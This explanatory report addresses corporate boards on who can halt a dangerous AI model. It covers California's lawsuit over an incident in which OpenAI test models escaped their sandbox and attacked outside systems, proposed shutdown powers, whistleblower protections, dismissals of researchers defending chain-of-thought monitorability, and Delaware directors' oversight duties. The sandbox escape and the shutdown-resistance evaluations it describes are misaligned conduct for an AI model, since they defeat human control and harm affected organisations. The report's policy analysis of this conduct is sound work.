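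OpenAI answered that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab". Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published technical and independent reports on the attack, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. The complaint about being singled out would be a weak defence if OpenAI's own testing broke the law. The safeguards matter more, because a judge is less likely to order changes that a company has already made.

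A final judgment could take years. To get a preliminary injunction before then, Bonta would have to show that the state will probably win and that waiting would do more harm than the injunction would. When a law provides for injunctions and a public authority shows that it will probably win, California courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant.

California's lawsuit against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft shows how slowly even a strong state case can move. The state sued in the same court in May 2020, partly under the same law, because the companies treated their drivers as contractors. A judge granted a preliminary injunction three months later, in August, but the companies never had to carry it out. An appeal court suspended the injunction after ten days and upheld it in October, and in November voters approved a measure, backed by the companies,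 that exempted them from the rule.

### Safety laws that contain no power to halt

California's best-known AI safety law, SB 53, would not have let the state stop the Hugging Face attack. The 2025 law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents. The deadline for reporting is 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the statutory text on Counsel Stack. The law also protects some whistleblowers. San Jose Inside's *Newsom Changes Mind on AI, Orders CA Agencies to Develop Safety Plans* describes it as a compromise that requires transparency instead of giving the state control.

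SB 53 can still support a halt indirectly, because it requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. A company that promised to stop at a certain danger level and then carried on would be breaking the law. But the attorney general can only seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and OpenAI earns that much in little more than ten minutes.

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 do not give any official the power to order a model halted. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 prohibited companies from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed that prohibition and brought the act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closer to SB 53. SB 315 has disclosure duties similar to those in the other two laws and also requires outside audits.

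State incident-reporting laws may not produce the evidence a court would need to order a halt. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that these laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the company must keep. If a company has deleted its logs by the time officials read its report, they will struggle to show a judge what happened.

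### California's proposed shutdown power

On 18 November 2026, two days after Bonta sued, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would give California the power it lacks to force a halt. State agencies wrote them with outside experts Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state could use this power when a company refuses to contain a system itself.

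UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans would lose control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect at once. A company could ask a court to suspend it, but the model would stay off until a judge agreed. The company would therefore have to persuade the judge, whereas in the Uber case the state had to persuade one before anything happened.

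Companies would also have to prepare for such an order by planning with their cloud suppliers how to stop training, disable agents and restrict access, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Independent evaluators would check whether a model could resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere.

Two less dramatic recommendations could matter as much to a board. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin explains that if a company couldn't prove it was meeting the state's safety standards, a court could forbid further model development until it did. The state could also cap the share of computing power a company devotes to AI systems doing AI research. Neither measure would require an emergency, and both could slow or stop a model long before its release.

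These are only recommendations. On 23 November Newsom said that his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted it passed within 30 days, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. By 2 December four lawmakers had drafted bills. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that Newsom did not name them, but that Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development and Senator Jerry McNerney one on safety standards and evaluations. It is unclear whether either bill contains the shutdown power. Newsom also planned an executive order to help agencies prepare, but the order cannot create a power that needs legislation.

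Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law. Lawmakers could not formally introduce a bill in the new legislature before its first meeting on 7 December. According to KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026), they were then due to be away until 4 January, when Becerra takes office.

An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. Lawmakers could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds vote in both houses, where Democrats hold that majority. Without a two-thirds vote, a law passed in a special session takes effect about three months after the session ends. Wiblin's account of this is more accurate than that of CalMatters, which presents a special session as another way to make the law effective immediately.

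Congress is considering similar proposals. After the Hugging Face attack, members of both parties introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. As of 23 November, neither California nor Congress had enacted a law granting such a power.

### Objections to a shutdown power

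In 2024, Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models completely. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible 'kill switch'* (2026), he feared that the bill would stifle innovation and objected that it exempted smaller models that might also be dangerous. The second objection also applies to the new plan, because it focuses on large developers.

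Defining the trigger for a shutdown order is a bigger problem. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that a shutdown law is of little use unless people know beforehand what evidence justifies an order and who may give it. Officials could disagree about whether almost any real case offers "compelling evidence" of an "imminent" catastrophe, even though that standard sounds strict. Even OpenAI's staff saw no need to stop the suspicious evaluation in late June, and state officials, with less information, would probably not have stopped it either. The power is more likely to be useful once an attack is under way, as in the Hugging Face attack, which lasted more than two days.

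*Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations* (Kay, 2026) raises the possibility that a kill switch is not technically feasible. Feasibility depends on where the model is running. OpenAI and Anthropic run their main models on computers that they or their suppliers control, so someone can shut the models off. According to Al Bayan, California's own report acknowledges that a model already running on independent outside servers is hard to disable.

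Wiblin, who supports the plan, expects companies to challenge it in court on three grounds: free speech, California's reach beyond its borders, and the lack of a hearing before the order takes effect. The third looks weakest, because in 1981 the US Supreme Court upheld a federal law that let inspectors close a dangerous mine immediately, before any hearing. That law defined what counted as a danger and gave the mine's owner a prompt review. A California law that did the same would be easier to defend.

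### Suppliers, customers, insurers and investors

A cloud supplier can stop a customer's service faster than any regulator. In January 2021 Amazon took the social network Parler off its servers with about a day's notice, because Parler had failed to remove posts encouraging violence. A federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service, and Parler was offline for about a month. Amazon relied on its contract with Parler, and its standard terms let it suspend a customer whose use threatens the security of others.

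An AI company's cloud supplier has strong reasons not to cut off its service. Amazon and Google each supply Anthropic with computing and own part of it, as Microsoft does with OpenAI. A supplier that stopped the service would lose a major customer's payments and some of the value of its stake in that customer. Large AI companies negotiate their own contracts, and the terms on suspension are mostly secret. No large cloud supplier is known to have cut off a leading AI company for safety reasons.

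Customers can stop using a model and take their money elsewhere. Anthropic's five largest customers could seriously damage the company by leaving together, but they would first need somewhere to move their work. Governments can also set conditions for suppliers. In March 2026, California Governor Newsom ordered agencies to plan how to vet AI companies' safeguards before signing contracts (Governor of California, *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order*, 2026). The listed safeguards concern illegal content, bias and civil rights, so a company could pass this vetting with a model that is dangerous in other ways.

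Insurers can raise their prices or refuse to cover AI risks. In late 2025 AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. An exclusion doesn't force a company to halt a model, and a company with OpenAI's reserves can carry a good deal of risk uninsured. Insurers could put more personal pressure on directors by withdrawing their liability insurance, which pays for their legal defence and some settlements. Without it, directors would risk their own money if they let a dangerous system run.

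All of these outsiders need reliable information, and most of it comes from the company, though that may slowly change. In the week of California's suit, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four external assessors that test companies' models or safeguards. They will get access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems where their work needs it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The announced terms give the assessors no power to stop anything, but a critical report from one of them could give a court or an insurer grounds to act.

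Investors who buy new shares have some influence because they can withhold their money. OpenAI is not very vulnerable to this in the short term because its reserves would cover about three years of operating losses at the July–September rate. Building data centres could use up the money sooner.

Ordinary shareholders have much less power. Under Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI's business and Anthropic, shareholders can't give the board orders about products. Shareholders of a listed company can propose resolutions at its annual meeting, but these are usually advisory, and US securities rules let companies leave out many proposals about ordinary business. A shareholder who thinks a model is dangerous can vote against directors, sell the shares or sue.

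Unlike shareholders of an ordinary company, shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue to enforce the directors' duty to its public purpose if they together own at least $2 million of its stock. Anthropic's investors gained that option when the company listed. A judge might find that the directors had ignored the purpose, but would probably be very reluctant to decide which models Anthropic may sell.

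## How a staff concern reaches the board

An engineer may want to warn the directors about the same managers who brief them on a model. Suppose an engineer testing an unreleased model finds that it can escape the sandbox, the sealed-off computer environment in which the test runs. The table shows the steps for reporting that finding to the directors and then outside the company. The steps vary between companies, and an engineer can skip some of them.

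| Step | Who can stop the report | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Line manager | The manager, by not passing it on | Often none, if the engineer only mentions it |
| Safety team | The head of the team, by rating the finding as minor | Test logs and an entry in the team's tracking system |
| Internal review body, such as OpenAI's SAG | Its members, or whoever sets its agenda | A written recommendation to the company's leaders |
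| Compliance officer or hotline | The investigator who closes the case | A dated case file |
| Board committee | Its chair, by leaving the report off the agenda | Meeting papers and minutes |
| Regulator or the public | Nobody at the company once the report is out, though fear of dismissal may keep the engineer from sending it | The agency's file, or a published account |

Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives directly to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a syndicated New York Times report. The employees say OpenAI added no security measures. Company spokesman Drew Pusateri said OpenAI takes such concerns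 seriously and has internal channels for them.

The emails reached people who could have halted the tests, and they left a record that the New York Times later read. No public evidence shows that the emails reached an outside director. Employees told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, make many of the daily decisions about security, and that Altman is not closely involved. Altman is a director as well as chief executive, so if he doesn't hear about a security warning, the board may not hear about it either, even if nobody hides it.

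### What OpenAI's earlier board did not hear

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, was one of the OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023. In May 2024 she said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. She also said that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not judge how well those processes worked.

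Two of the directors who replaced the old board, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, replied in *The Economist* that they did not accept her claims. They described ChatGPT as a research project that ran on GPT-3.5, a model OpenAI had already offered for more than eight months, and said they had found Altman highly forthcoming. Altman said he disagreed with her recollection of events. Managers might not have thought the launch worth the board's time because GPT-3.5 was already available. But that doesn't show that anyone told the old board beforehand, and the launch turned out to be the most important in the company's history.

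The second case concerns an early version of GPT-4, which Microsoft tested on users in India in late 2022 without approval from the joint safety board it had set up with OpenAI to review such releases. Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey writes in *The Optimist* (2025) that the independent directors found out when an OpenAI employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned the missing approval at the meeting. Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4. It later acknowledged that some had used an early version, and that the joint board had not reviewed them first.

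In the Indian case, the concern reached the board only because an employee happened to meet a director and decided to speak. A board can rely less on luck by listing events that managers must report to it, such as any test on the public that skipped a required approval.

After Altman's return, OpenAI commissioned a law firm to review the dismissal. The review found in March 2024 that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that employees had no way to give the investigators information confidentially. If so, the review may have missed evidence from people who were afraid to give their names. OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors at the same time as the review's result.

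### The written channels at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. Staff can take a concern to their manager, human resources or legal staff. They can also report it anonymously through a hotline, the Integrity Line. The policy forbids retaliation and says that confidentiality agreements do not stop employees from reporting to government agencies. The *Preparedness Framework* adds that any employee can use this policy to report a suspected breach of the framework, and it commits OpenAI to investigating such reports.

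Anonymity protects the person who reports a concern, but it doesn't guarantee that the report gets past management, because legal and human resources staff work for the chief executive.

Anthropic's process is narrower but has a clearer route to the directors. Under the 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, staff can anonymously report a possible breach of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who must regularly update the board on substantial cases and overall trends. Because this officer also approves models, an engineer may need to complain about the officer's own decision. Anthropic promises a way to take such complaints to one or more directors. It also promises to protect staff from retaliation for reporting.

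The main weakness of the process is that it covers only breaches of the policy. An engineer who thinks the policy itself allows something dangerous has no breach to report and would have to argue for changing the policy, which is harder to do anonymously.

An employment contract can prevent staff from raising concerns even when a written policy allows it. When Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although this put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) credits media coverage, rather than the law, with making OpenAI back down. Under its policy, Anthropic will not use such clauses to keep current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

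### Whom the law protects

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that their employer has broken the law, so they are of little use to an engineer whose employer is doing something dangerous but legal. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint in an open letter in June 2024, as Sayidali and colleagues note.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

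The protection applies when the employee tells the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. If the company punishes the employee and the case goes to court, the employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee even without the report.

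Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. Whoever files a report gets a monthly update on the investigation. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out anyone a given report accuses.

This briefing rule is the closest thing in US law to a guaranteed route from an engineer to the board, but it is slow. A company could comply and still not tell the board until late September about a warning raised in early July. The rule also covers only concerns raised through the anonymous channel, so an email to an executive, like those the two OpenAI employees sent, may never reach the board.

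OpenAI's structure creates another difficulty, because the rule names the developer's own directors and the developer is presumably OpenAI Group. Neither Kolter nor Christiano is a director of the Group, although Kolter is entitled to the information its directors regularly get.

SB 53 does not mention contractors or former staff. It also leaves out engineers whose jobs don't involve safety incidents, although one of them could easily be the first to notice a fault. California's general whistleblower law protects those engineers, but only if they report a suspected violation of law. Reporting a danger below the catastrophic threshold may not be protected. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody, so an employee who had predicted it would probably have had to argue that something much worse could follow, or that OpenAI was breaking its own published framework.

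EU law protects many more people. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors, suppliers' staff, former employees, job applicants and shareholders as well as current employees. Companies with at least 50 workers must run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Whistleblowers may go directly to the authorities instead. The directive protects them for going to the press mainly when earlier reports brought no adequate action or the public is in imminent danger.

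But the directive covers only breaches. These include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as well as plainly unlawful conduct, but not a danger that the AI Act doesn't address. Each member state decides whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports. The directive doesn't require anyone to brief directors. It also works through member states' national laws, so an engineer employed in San Francisco would have difficulty relying on it.

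The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill several of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses that might let someone steal AI technology, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to the public. The last category covers lawful but dangerous conduct and doesn't have SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties. As introduced, the bill protects reports to the company, federal agencies and Congress, but not to journalists or outside safety researchers.

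The bill was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in early January, it lapses and someone must reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses in the next Congress, and Grassley will lose the chairmanship of the Senate Judiciary Committee.

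### The dismissals of October 2026

In the week before 8 October 2026, three safety researchers who had lost their jobs at OpenAI were preparing a letter to the bodies that oversee safety there. Tomek Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR, the outside group that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Mikita Balesni had tested models for misaligned behaviour.

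All three worked to preserve monitorability, people's ability to check a model's reasoning. Current models write out much of their reasoning before they answer, and people can read this "chain of thought" to catch a model planning something it shouldn't. During the summer, staff at several AI companies discussed designs that would reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid such designs.

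Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel with about two dozen members, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in Hindustan Times. If so, the concern reached at least one director, but it is not public who that was or whether the director raised it with the SSC.

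On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its investigators asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had sent Greenblatt disappearing messages on Signal. About a week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

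The researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons. Korbak wrote that the company told him, only verbally and without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces his post). Balesni understood OpenAI to be implying that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denies this, saying he had permission to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email.

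Korbak, Wang and Balesni explain in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that Wang had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access. The department didn't, and the executive's messages kept appearing among her own. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes. The three also deny being the source for The Information, and Greenblatt denies leaking to it.

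OpenAI disputes their version. Its research leaders said in a statement on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they also described a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter disclosed, and said that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman later said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that the company did not object to Wang's access to the inbox in itself. OpenAI has not said publicly what the further breach was.

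The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. An employer may have good legal reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal, whether its case is strong or weak. The researchers can't answer an accusation that they say nobody has put to them. In their letter, for example, they mention a rumour about a board-level memo and say that OpenAI never raised it with them.

### The letter to the SSC

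The researchers addressed their letter to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council, which they also regarded as responsible for overseeing safety. They published it on 8 October and did not ask for their jobs back. They made three requests:

1. OpenAI should keep its September promise to embed outside safety auditors in the company, and should not use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR.
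2. It should preserve the monitorability of its most advanced models, and not go ahead with developments that reduce it further while safety depends on it.
3. It should publicly reaffirm that staff can raise concerns inside and outside the company, and write down how they may work with outside safety organisations.

None of the three bodies has replied publicly, and the answers came from management. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a memo in which a research leader told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the recommendations. Thezvi points out that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it meant it, and suggests judging the company by the rules it later writes for contact with outsiders.

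By that test, the results so far are mixed. OpenAI later reported a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. In November, OpenAI announced its agreements with four external assessors, including METR. It agreed that the industry needs a shared commitment on monitorability, but that is weaker than promising to stop a particular design. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI has given staff the written rules. Anthropic's agreement with METR is one example of such a rule, under which employees should share information with METR's staff, except in listed categories such as model architectures.

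Korbak and colleagues were most worried about the effect on people still at OpenAI. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise concerns or talk to third parties. Staff could feel this way even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, because they can't see those grounds either. The risk for a board is that an engineer won't report the next finding. The SSC could reduce that risk without publishing anything about the three people dismissed. It could read the investigation file itself, tell staff whether it agreed with the outcome, and have the company state which contacts with outsiders it allows.

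SB 53 would probably protect only part of what the researchers did. The law protects staff in their kind of job when they warn a superior about a catastrophic danger, but it doesn't cover messages to Greenblatt, because its list of recipients includes neither nonprofit researchers nor outside auditors. Companies increasingly want their safety staff to work closely with such people, and the law leaves the terms of that work to the employer.

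Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissals on 29 October, asking what the three had shared, with whom, and why this was a reason to dismiss them. They also asked him to promise not to dismiss staff for sharing safety information. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), they complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter, on 31 August, had left out the two employees' warnings about monitoring. The lawmakers set a deadline of 13 November, but it is not publicly known whether OpenAI met it.

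OpenAI has faced similar accusations before. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom it dismissed in April 2024, says he sent board members a memo about weak security, received a formal warning for it, and later heard that the memo was one reason for his dismissal. OpenAI said that his security concerns did not lead to his departure. According to Transformer, he was reportedly dismissed over an alleged leak. In January 2026 the company dismissed a safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch. It cited sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and said that her objections played no part in the dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody in such a position can prove retaliation. The company has about as much difficulty disproving it while it keeps the file private.

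### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned later that autumn and criticised the company publicly. In three and a half years there, he had helped to draft the *Preparedness Framework* and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models. His essay in *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", is summarised in The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

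Robinson objects to OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear, which the company calls iterative deployment. He thinks this has become too risky for systems as capable as today's, and wants safeguards closer to those in nuclear power and aviation. He traces the problem to the confidence of people who are used to succeeding. Before companies build much more capable systems, he writes, they need new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is looking. He also urges them to use the safety expertise of other industries, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

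OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It had done both in the previous few months, which partly supports its reply. Robinson could answer that the pauses followed incidents, which is the pattern he was criticising.

His essay is harder for a board to act on than a test result, because directors cannot switch off a culture. But he oversaw 12 safety reports, and the SSC could ask him which of the launches they covered went ahead too early and what the reports left out. Directors who routinely interview departing safety staff can hear such criticism before it appears in a magazine.

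### What a report needs

An engineer can't control what managers do with a warning but can make it harder to set aside. A usable report has a claim, the evidence for it, instructions for reproducing the result, a requested decision and a date. OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face attack offers material for an example. By 26 May 2026, models under test had reached the open internet through a software vulnerability, and an internal team noticed, according to Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. What that team wrote down is not public. A report to the directors could have looked like this:

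1. The claim would be one sentence that somebody could prove wrong: "Models in our cybersecurity tests can leave the sandbox and reach the internet." A statement that testing is unsafe would be too vague to check.
2. The evidence would be the network logs, with times, the number of test runs examined and the number in which it happened. The engineer would also say what is still unknown, such as whether any model had entered another company's systems.
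3. To let someone else reproduce the result, the report would name the version of the model, the settings and the vulnerability. A colleague outside the team should be able to repeat the test, on a network where an escape would do no harm. If repeating it is too dangerous, the report should say so and point to the preserved logs.
4. The requested decision would be specific and no larger than the evidence supports: stop these tests until engineers have closed the vulnerability and a second team has confirmed it. A director can approve that in one meeting. A request to "take security more seriously" gives a director nothing to approve.
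5. The date would be the last moment at which the decision is still useful, here the start of the next round of tests. The report would also say who will decide, and to whom the engineer will take it if no answer has come by then.

The engineer should record when the report was sent and who received it, but leave confidential files on the company's systems. Copying them to a personal phone or account could give the employer a separate reason to dismiss the engineer, and a court might accept that reason even if the warning was right.

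## What the law requires of directors who have been warned

The law requires directors who have been warned about an AI system to deal with the warning in good faith, but it gives them wide freedom to decide how and seldom requires them to halt the system.

Directors' duties depend on the state where their company is incorporated, which is often not where it has its offices. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are based in San Francisco but incorporated in Delaware. Alphabet and Meta were also Delaware corporations in 2025. Delaware has a specialist business court, the Court of Chancery, whose rulings judges elsewhere often follow. Other states have tried to attract companies away from Delaware by arguing that it is too hard on directors, according to Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026). The cases below give that argument little support.

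### Freedom to continue or to halt

Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors made a decision on an informed basis, in good faith and without a conflict of interest. Anyone who challenges the decision has to disprove at least one of these. Otherwise, the judge does not consider whether the decision was wise, and almost any rational business purpose is enough to uphold it.

A board that reads the test results and questions the people who ran the tests is therefore protected whether it withholds the model or continues, even if withholding it costs billions in sales. *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) repeats an earlier ruling that the presumption also covers how a director chooses to respond to a red flag. Suppose directors learn that a model sometimes escapes its sandbox. They question the safety team, order closer monitoring and let the tests go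 on. If the monitoring then fails, the presumption still protects them.

Delaware law can protect directors who remove a chief executive, which they might have to do to enforce a halt. In April 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery upheld a supermarket group's decision to suspend and later dismiss its chief executive, because the directors had acted in good faith (*DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*).

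The business judgment rule protects directors only when they have made a decision. A deliberate choice to do nothing qualifies, but never discussing the warning does not. Directors must also inform themselves before deciding. In 1985 Delaware's Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, grossly negligent for approving its sale at a two-hour meeting without reading the documents.

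The state then allowed companies to adopt a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies have one. In a 2026 merger decision published by Delaware Courts, the judge dismissed the claims against every director except the conflicted chief executive and one who had secretly negotiated a consulting deal. The clause does not cover bad faith, so a shareholder who wants damages from directors over an ignored warning usually has to prove bad faith.

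### The oversight duty

That claim takes its name from Caremark, a healthcare company whose shareholders sued after it paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. In the 1996 ruling and a later one that confirmed it, Delaware's courts set out two ways in which directors can breach their oversight duty:

1. They make no real attempt to set up a system that brings the company's central risks to the board.
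2. They have such a system but consciously fail to monitor it, or consciously ignore a red flag that it brings them.

Either way, directors are liable only if they knew they were not doing their job. Even gross negligence is not enough. The judge in the original case called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

### What Blue Bell's directors did not hear

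Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice-cream maker, recalled all its products in April 2015 because they contained listeria bacteria, which killed three people. The company temporarily closed all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce, and a shareholder sued the directors.

According to his complaint, managers had been warned for years. From 2009, inspectors reported faults such as condensation dripping into ice-cream cartons, and tests found listeria five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. The directors heard almost none of this. In September 2014, a manager told them that a sanitation audit had gone well. The board met on 19 February 2015, six days after the company learned that Texas health officials had found listeria in its samples, but did not discuss the finding. It first discussed it on 25 February, two days after a limited recall had begun, and then left the response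 to management.

A lower court dismissed the suit against Blue Bell's directors, but Delaware's Supreme Court revived it in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019). Strine wrote that directors must at least try to set up "a reasonable board-level system of monitoring and reporting". The suit alleged that Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee, no regular time on its agenda for food safety, and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The directors pointed to the company's safety manuals and regular government inspections, but Strine answered that these showed what management did, not what the board did. The parties later settled for $60 million, so no court decided whether the directors were liable.

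An AI company that gives its directors the quarterly briefings that SB 53 requires would start from a better position.

### Boeing's two cases

Boeing's board heard more than Blue Bell's, but mostly from its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg. In October 2018, a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after new software repeatedly pushed its nose down, killing 189 people. US aviation regulators estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would have a fatal crash every two to three years. Muilenburg first wrote to the directors a week after the crash to say the fleet was safe. When the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had not told pilots about the software, he called the article "categorically false".

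He then invited the directors to an optional call, for which there are no minutes. At their December meeting they set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. In February 2019 they decided to delay any investigation. Less than a month later, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. The board first discussed grounding the aircraft after regulators had grounded it.

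Staff warnings never reached Boeing's directors. In the summer of 2018, a senior engineer at the factory wrote to his managers that he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing plane. The company's internal safety review body had no way of reporting to the board, and no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety.

The shareholders alleged that Boeing's board had set up no system for monitoring aircraft safety and had then ignored the first crash, which was a red flag. *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) held that they had a case on both grounds, though the judge had to accept the facts in their complaint as true at that stage.

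The case settled for $237.5 million, one of the largest settlements of its kind, according to *Duty of Oversight* (2026). The directors' insurers paid the money to Boeing, not to the victims' families. Boeing had already set up a board committee for aerospace safety in 2019 and split the posts of chief executive and chair. In the settlement, it agreed to have at least three directors with relevant expertise and to meet substantial requirements for reporting to the board and the safety committee.

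Those reforms helped the directors win the next case. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet because workers had not put back four bolts. Shareholders sued again and listed dozens of red flags in the board's papers. Zurn dismissed the suit on 13 August 2026. The board had discussed safety at every meeting, and its safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years, including within a day of the accident. Much of what the directors had read was unrelated to the missing bolts. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* notes that they had also agreed to slow production for the sake of quality.

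Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) draws a three-part test from the ruling. The warning must clearly signal illegality or impending damage to the company, the directors must consciously ignore it, and it must relate closely to the harm that follows. If a cyberattack were launched from one of an AI company's tests, a warning that nobody was properly monitoring those tests would be closely related, but a warning about a chatbot's effect on teenagers would not. In *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, Yim, Cohen and colleagues read the ruling as moving the law back towards protecting directors.

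### Executives who receive the warning first

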